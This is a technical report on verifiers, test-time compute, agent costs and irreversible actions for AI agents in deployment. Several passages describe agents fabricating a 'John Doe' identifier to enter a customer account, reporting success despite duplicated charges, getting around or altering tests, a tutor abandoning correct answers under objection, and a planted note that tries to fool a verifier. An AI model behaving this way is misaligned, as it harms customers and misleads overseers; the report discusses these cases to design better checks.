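| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting stops improving after a while (at around 128 solutions in the first case), and checking is the better use of compute only after that point. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote. Voting also can't be used for tasks such as programming, where two correct answers rarely look alike.

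As compute (C) grew, the best number of solutions rose as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a system should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often. These exponents come from one small model and will differ for others.

Better checking can also take less compute. Training the verifier cut the compute it needed by a factor of up to 16, and a trained verifier can be smaller than the generator. Checking selectively also helps. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), a system that checked every intermediate step made 64 verifier calls and reached 45.0% on a mathematics test. A version that used learned rules to choose which steps to check made 54 calls and reached 51.8%.

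### What agents cost in 2026

The $0.05 per query assumed in the hypothetical case is about right for a cheap model on a small programming task, but far too low for a leading model on a long one. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports costs that the evaluator Artificial Analysis measured in August 2026, averaged over tasks from nine evaluations of economically useful work. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, published the cost of having agents attempt 21 small programming tasks three times each.

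| Date | Model | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.54 per task | 59 points |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $2.03 per task | 61 points |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $2.75 per task | 60 points |
| September 2026 | GLM 5.3 Flash | $0.05 per run | 83% solved |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.6 | about $0.79 per run | 83% solved |

Choosing a different model can change the cost more than choosing between revision and resampling. Training is also easier to justify when each task costs more. If training cut the cost of a task from $2 to $1, the savings would cover a training cost of $200,000 after 200,000 tasks.

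Heavy use costs much more. Udinmwen reported in November that the coding agents of some OpenAI researchers cost up to $23,000 a day (*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). The company's researchers have recently been doubling their use about once a month, according to Emberson (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Emberson values this use at the prices customers pay, which may be well above what it costs OpenAI.

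The cost of a single run can also be far from the average. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 software problems four times. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The expensive runs were hardly more accurate, and they more often involved viewing and editing the same files again. Models also tended to spend more on the problems that none of them solved than on those that all of them solved, apparently because they couldn't detect when to stop. A limit on spending per task would therefore save money mainly on attempts that were going to fail anyway.

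### When each option is cheapest

A loop is cheaper than training if someone replaces the model or the task changes before the system has answered the break-even number of queries. The loop also has the advantage when most first attempts pass, because the system runs further rounds only on the rest. Training is cheaper for a large, stable stream of similar queries, if it doesn't lengthen the answers too much.

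Resampling needs no training and no long context, so it can be cheaper than both. Suppose that a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, and that a revision succeeds with probability u but costs r times as much. Resampling gives more successes per dollar when

p > u / r

If a revision takes 2.5 times as much compute as a fresh attempt, it has to succeed more than 2.5 times as often to be the better choice. Both success rates should come from problems the model has already failed at least once, since those are the ones where the system must choose between revising and starting again. The first revision tends to bring much of the total gain, so the success rate usually falls in later rounds, while the growing history increases the compute each revision takes. A system may therefore do best to revise once or twice and then start again. Fresh attempts are a poor choice when they almost never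 succeed, or when no verifier or vote can identify the right answer.

A fair comparison of these options has to hold the total cost per query equal, counting input tokens, feedback, verifier calls, and the training cost F divided by a stated number of queries. All the systems should also use the same verifier and have the same information, or a difference in checking will look like a difference in strategy.

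Even token counts can be a misleading measure of cost. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares systems by the number of thinking tokens requested rather than by the reported counts, which it describes as unreliable. But models may not use all the tokens they are allowed, so systems with equal budgets may differ in cost. By one measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 1,270 tokens of a 10,000-token budget.

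Caching can also distort cost comparisons. When Yang and colleagues ran several versions of an agent side by side, some versions read text that others had already put in the cache. As a result, one method seemed to raise costs by only 8%. When they counted only the cache savings each run could have produced alone, the true increase was 36%. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* deals with a related problem by pricing each model at its typical rate of cache use instead of the rate in a single test run.

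## Choosing an approach for deployment

Cost only matters when choosing among systems that are accurate and safe enough to use. Five questions help to identify them:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does a trustworthy check exist? | Run it on every answer and use its reports for revision | Look for evidence, withhold doubtful answers, or have a person review them |
| Can the developer change the weights? | Training can make first attempts more accurate | Only prompts, tools and checks at inference are available |
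| Can someone undo the system's actions? | The system can act, check the result and retry | The check has to come before the action |
| Do the rules change often? | Keep them in an external verifier | Training the model to follow them is also reasonable |
| Must each answer come with evidence? | Attach a test result, a proof or a source | Good average accuracy may be enough |

Some actions can be harder to undo than others, even within one system. For example, a coding agent's edits to its own copy of a program are easy to undo, but an email it has sent is not.

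### Actions that nobody can undo

A feedback loop is safe only when a failed attempt does no harm, as with a draft. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always roll back a model's context by cutting off the latest text, but can only sometimes undo changes in the outside world. Rejecting a payment or an email after it has been sent is too late, so the verifier has to examine the proposed action before any software carries it out. The model can then revise the proposal as often as the budget allows.

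*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for truly undoing an action. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition because people may already have read it. Restoring a saved file can also do damage if a colleague has edited it since. Few systems offer any way to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

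Retrying can also repeat an action that has already worked. If an agent charges a customer's card and the connection times out, the charge may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services with faults like this. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models nearly always checked the records before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, the records did not yet show it, so the models often sent it again. Both requests then took effect, duplicating the action in 56% of episodes.

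Li proves that checking the records can't reliably prevent duplicate requests unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent can't distinguish it from a lost one. The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses on every retry, so that the service carries out the request only once. When every service accepted such keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agent reported completing the task in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so its own report is a poor way to detect duplicates.

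Where a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, checking its records still helps. In a small simulation in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), an agent that retried without checking produced duplicates in about 42% of runs, while one that checked the records and never retried produced them in about 20%. But avoiding duplicates doesn't show whether the action happened. One set-up in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) produced no duplicates in 100 trials but left the outcome uncertain in all of them. A system also needs a way to look up the outcome, or a person it can ask.

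### Rules that change

Suppose a shop lowers the maximum refund its agent may give from $100 to $50. If an external verifier enforces the limit, a developer changes one number in the verifier's program, and the new limit applies from the next refund request.

A trained model contains no such number to edit, because what it learned about refunds is spread across many weights. To change it, the developer usually has to train the model further, which means preparing new examples or rewards and then testing whether anything else got worse. The old habit may also survive the training. Davidson and colleagues found that models trained on a new answer to a question still accepted the old answer as true.

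However, changing the verifier doesn't change what the model tends to propose. A model that learned the $100 limit may keep proposing $80 refunds, and the verifier will block each one until someone updates the prompt or retrains the model. So the shop's refunds follow the new limit immediately, but the shop may pay for extra attempts for a while.

External rules can also be kept when the model is replaced. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) used the same verifiers with Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and all three completed more tasks.

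### Checking while the model reasons

The interwhen system checks a model's reasoning before the answer is finished. Before deployment, a strong language model turns a written policy into small checking programs. At inference, software regularly copies the reasoning model's run and prompts the copy to report its current state, such as the moves it has made so far in a maze. The programs check that state while the original run continues. If they find a violation, the software discards everything the model has written since the copy and resumes from there with an explanation of the error. After five corrections, the system stops and returns no solution. Actions that change something outside the model, such as placing an order or making a booking, have to wait until the check is complete.

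Catching errors early improved accuracy. With the same verifiers and up to four attempts, interwhen solved 97.9% of mazes, compared with 88.8% when the verifiers checked only finished answers. It can also save computation. On the Game of 24, interwhen reached 97.2% accuracy with about 62% of the tokens that Qwen3 used without checks.

On customer service tasks for a telephone company, verifiers based only on the written policy raised Qwen3's success rate from 32% to 42%. Rules that the researchers added after studying failed runs raised it to 71%, and a further check that listed the actions each request should need raised it to 88%. Some of the added rules filled gaps in the policy. For example, the policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 gigabytes, but the tests required exactly 2. A company can also use failures to improve its rules, but it should then measure the success rate on tasks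 that nobody used to write them.

### Does blocking actions cost success?

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about checks during operation. They gave two small open models airline and retail customer-service tasks, and prompted each one to also act as a verifier that could block an action and explain why. They report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations, but the agents completed at most about 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. The agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens and seldom found a permitted alternative after a block.

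The published results don't show that enforcement reduces safe success, although *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), lists this experiment as evidence that it does. Depending on the model and task, the agents completed 0–2.6% of tasks safely without the verifier and 0–4.7% with a verifier that knew the rules. This verifier did achieve little for the resources it used. On retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal while breaking a rule in 21.2% of episodes without the verifier and 20.9% with it, which is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94%. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence as very uncertain because nobody has replicated it.

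Many of the violations involved made-up identifiers. In one case, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. An ordinary program could block this by accepting only identifiers that the customer or an earlier search had supplied.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used programs of this sort. Before an agent changed an airline booking, four small programs checked the change against the booking records and the airline's rules. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. Blocking forbidden changes helped because the booking system would otherwise have made them without any error message, leaving the final records wrong. In a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden requests, the programs brought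 no improvement.

An agent also does better when it is told why the verifier blocked it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier written in Lean with five Qwen models. Average task success was 72.7% without the verifier, 68.9% when the agent was told only that its action had not gone through, and 70.9% when it was also given the broken rule and a hint. The verifier reduced the number of forbidden actions that changed the records from at least 33 to zero. So blocking need not lower task success much if the verifier is reliable and the agent has a permitted alternative.

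### When no check can settle the answer

A system without a verifier can use the model's uncertainty to decide which answers to retry, much like the gates that Zhang trained. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 answer 12,032 multiple-choice questions and asked it to reconsider the 61% on which its probabilities were spread over several options. The second attempts corrected 2,912 answers and made 107 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 60.7% to 84.0%. Reconsidering every answer would have added only 0.3 points more.

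These gains are unlikely to carry over to most systems. DeepSeek's first answers on history questions were 14% correct, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so much of the improvement probably came from correcting unusually poor first answers. Three other models gained 0.9 to 2.7 points. On an easier test where DeepSeek started at 91.1%, it gained 0.05 points. The method also can't catch confident mistakes, and about 510 of the 4,685 answers DeepSeek didn't reconsider were wrong.

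If the model lacks a fact, another attempt won't supply it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews the alternatives, including searching for a source, giving only the part of the answer that the evidence supports, and abstaining. For example, if a document gives the place of a meeting but not the date, the system can report the place and flag the date as missing. Agreement among the model's own answers is weaker evidence than a good source.

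Revising an answer to fit a source is also risky because it can change the answer's meaning. Huang compares two editing systems that received the same retrieved evidence. On one set of questions, EFEC raised the score for supported statements by 12.9 points but preserved the draft's meaning in only 16% of cases. RARR, which makes more limited changes, raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the meaning in 90%.

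Abstention can make a system look more accurate than it is. If C is the share of questions it answers and R is the error rate among those answers, then

errors per question asked = C × R

A system that answers 1,000 questions with a 10% error rate makes 100 errors. If it answers only 500 of them at the same error rate, it makes 50 errors, but its answers are no more reliable. A developer should therefore report the share of questions answered (C) and the error rate among those answers (R) separately, along with how many of the withheld answers would have been right.

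### Protecting and maintaining the verifier

An agent shouldn't have permission to edit its tests, its rules or the records behind them, because it could then make the verifier accept anything. The verifier also has to ignore unsupported claims in the text it receives. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an attacker plants a note claiming that a customer has already approved a product exchange. The verifier checks the company's own records for the approval, so neither the note nor the agent can supply it.

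Developers also have to decide what happens when the verifier itself fails. Sankar and colleagues block the action if any evidence is missing or malformed, whereas Reddy and colleagues let it through if a checking program crashes, so that faulty programs don't stop legitimate work. Blocking is safer for irreversible actions, but strict controls can also make agents less useful. When Sankar and colleagues limited agents to reading records in a test of resistance to attacks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

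The rules need checking as well. Even if the verifier is proved correct, someone who understands the policy has to confirm that the formal rules match it. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25–34% of language models' translations of task descriptions into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Rules that look sensible can also work badly in practice. In the airline experiment, the program that checked cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while the one that checked baggage changes was right only 2 of 42 times. Developers can find such faults by reviewing a sample of blocked actions and by rerunning known good and bad cases whenever the rules, the tools or the model change.

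The verifier should be on during these tests. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so records of an agent working without a verifier may not predict how it behaves with one.

### Where people fit in

People are most useful for approving the rules, authorizing irreversible actions and inspecting a sample of accepted answers. But reviewers, like other verifiers, can accept wrong answers, especially when they are asked for approval often. Waghmare and Sufi applied one of their approval policies to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and found that it would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per run.

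Their own study also shows how cursory a review can become. A reviewer rated how reversible 148 tools are, as a check on the study's ratings, but for 139 he approved an AI's proposals in batches. Some of the proposals contained mistakes, such as omitting a tool's ability to save a file. A company can measure the problem by adding known errors to the material its reviewers see and counting how many they catch.

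### A coding agent with a good test suite

If a company uses a commercial model whose weights it can't change, and its software has a thorough test suite, an external feedback loop is a good fit. The agent works on a separate copy of the program, where edits are easy to undo, and receives the test results after each attempt. It revises once or twice and then starts again from the original task. A person approves the final change before it reaches users, because a faulty release could destroy data.

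The likely failure is a program that passes the tests but is wrong, because the tests missed something or the agent found a way around them. Before release, the company should measure what share of accepted programs fail a separate set of tests or an expert's review. It should report this figure separately for hard tasks, since the trust formula predicts that an accepted program is less likely to be correct when the agent rarely succeeds. It should also compare revision with fresh attempts at the same cost, and count how often the agent tries to alter the tests.

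### A high-volume mathematics tutor

Suppose another company runs an open model that answers millions of similar school mathematics questions. Training is a good fit because the company can change the weights, the subject is stable, answer keys are plentiful, and students don't want to wait through several rounds of revision. The company can use RLVR to improve the model's solutions and train it to judge answers. A program that does arithmetic and algebra can still check many of the final answers with little compute, so the company has little reason to drop the verifier altogether.

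The tutor's likely failure is giving a correct answer with a faulty explanation, because the training reward depended only on the answer. It may also abandon a right answer when a student objects. It also has to find mistakes in students' work. GPT-4o did so for only about half of the grade-school solutions in the test by Srivatsa and colleagues.

Before release, the company should measure first-attempt accuracy on new questions written in students' own words, have teachers grade the explanations, and test how often the tutor finds a student's first mistake. It should also have testers object to both right and wrong answers, and record the correction and corruption rates. It can then use the break-even calculation to check whether the expected number of questions justifies the cost of training.

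### A drafter of medical letters

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft letters to patients' family doctors. No program can check whether a letter is correct and complete, and nobody can recall a letter once a doctor has acted on it. Training might reduce errors, but it wouldn't provide evidence for any particular statement. The model should therefore write only from the patient's record, link each statement to the passage that supports it, and leave a marked gap where the record lacks information or contradicts itself. Ordinary programs can check that names, dates and doses match the record. A clinician then checks the draft against the record and signs it before the hospital sends it.

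The likely failure is a fluent statement that the record doesn't support, such as a plausible reason for stopping a medicine. Huang describes the same risk in document summaries, where a model may add a likely cause for an event. The letter may also leave out something important, and links to sources can't reveal the omission. It may also accurately repeat a record that is out of date.

Before release, clinicians should compare a sample of drafts with the full records and count unsupported statements, omissions, and gaps that the record could have filled. The hospital should also plant errors in some drafts in a trial and measure how many the clinicians catch at their normal working pace. If they miss many, a signature offers little protection, and the hospital should limit the system to letters simple enough to check properly.
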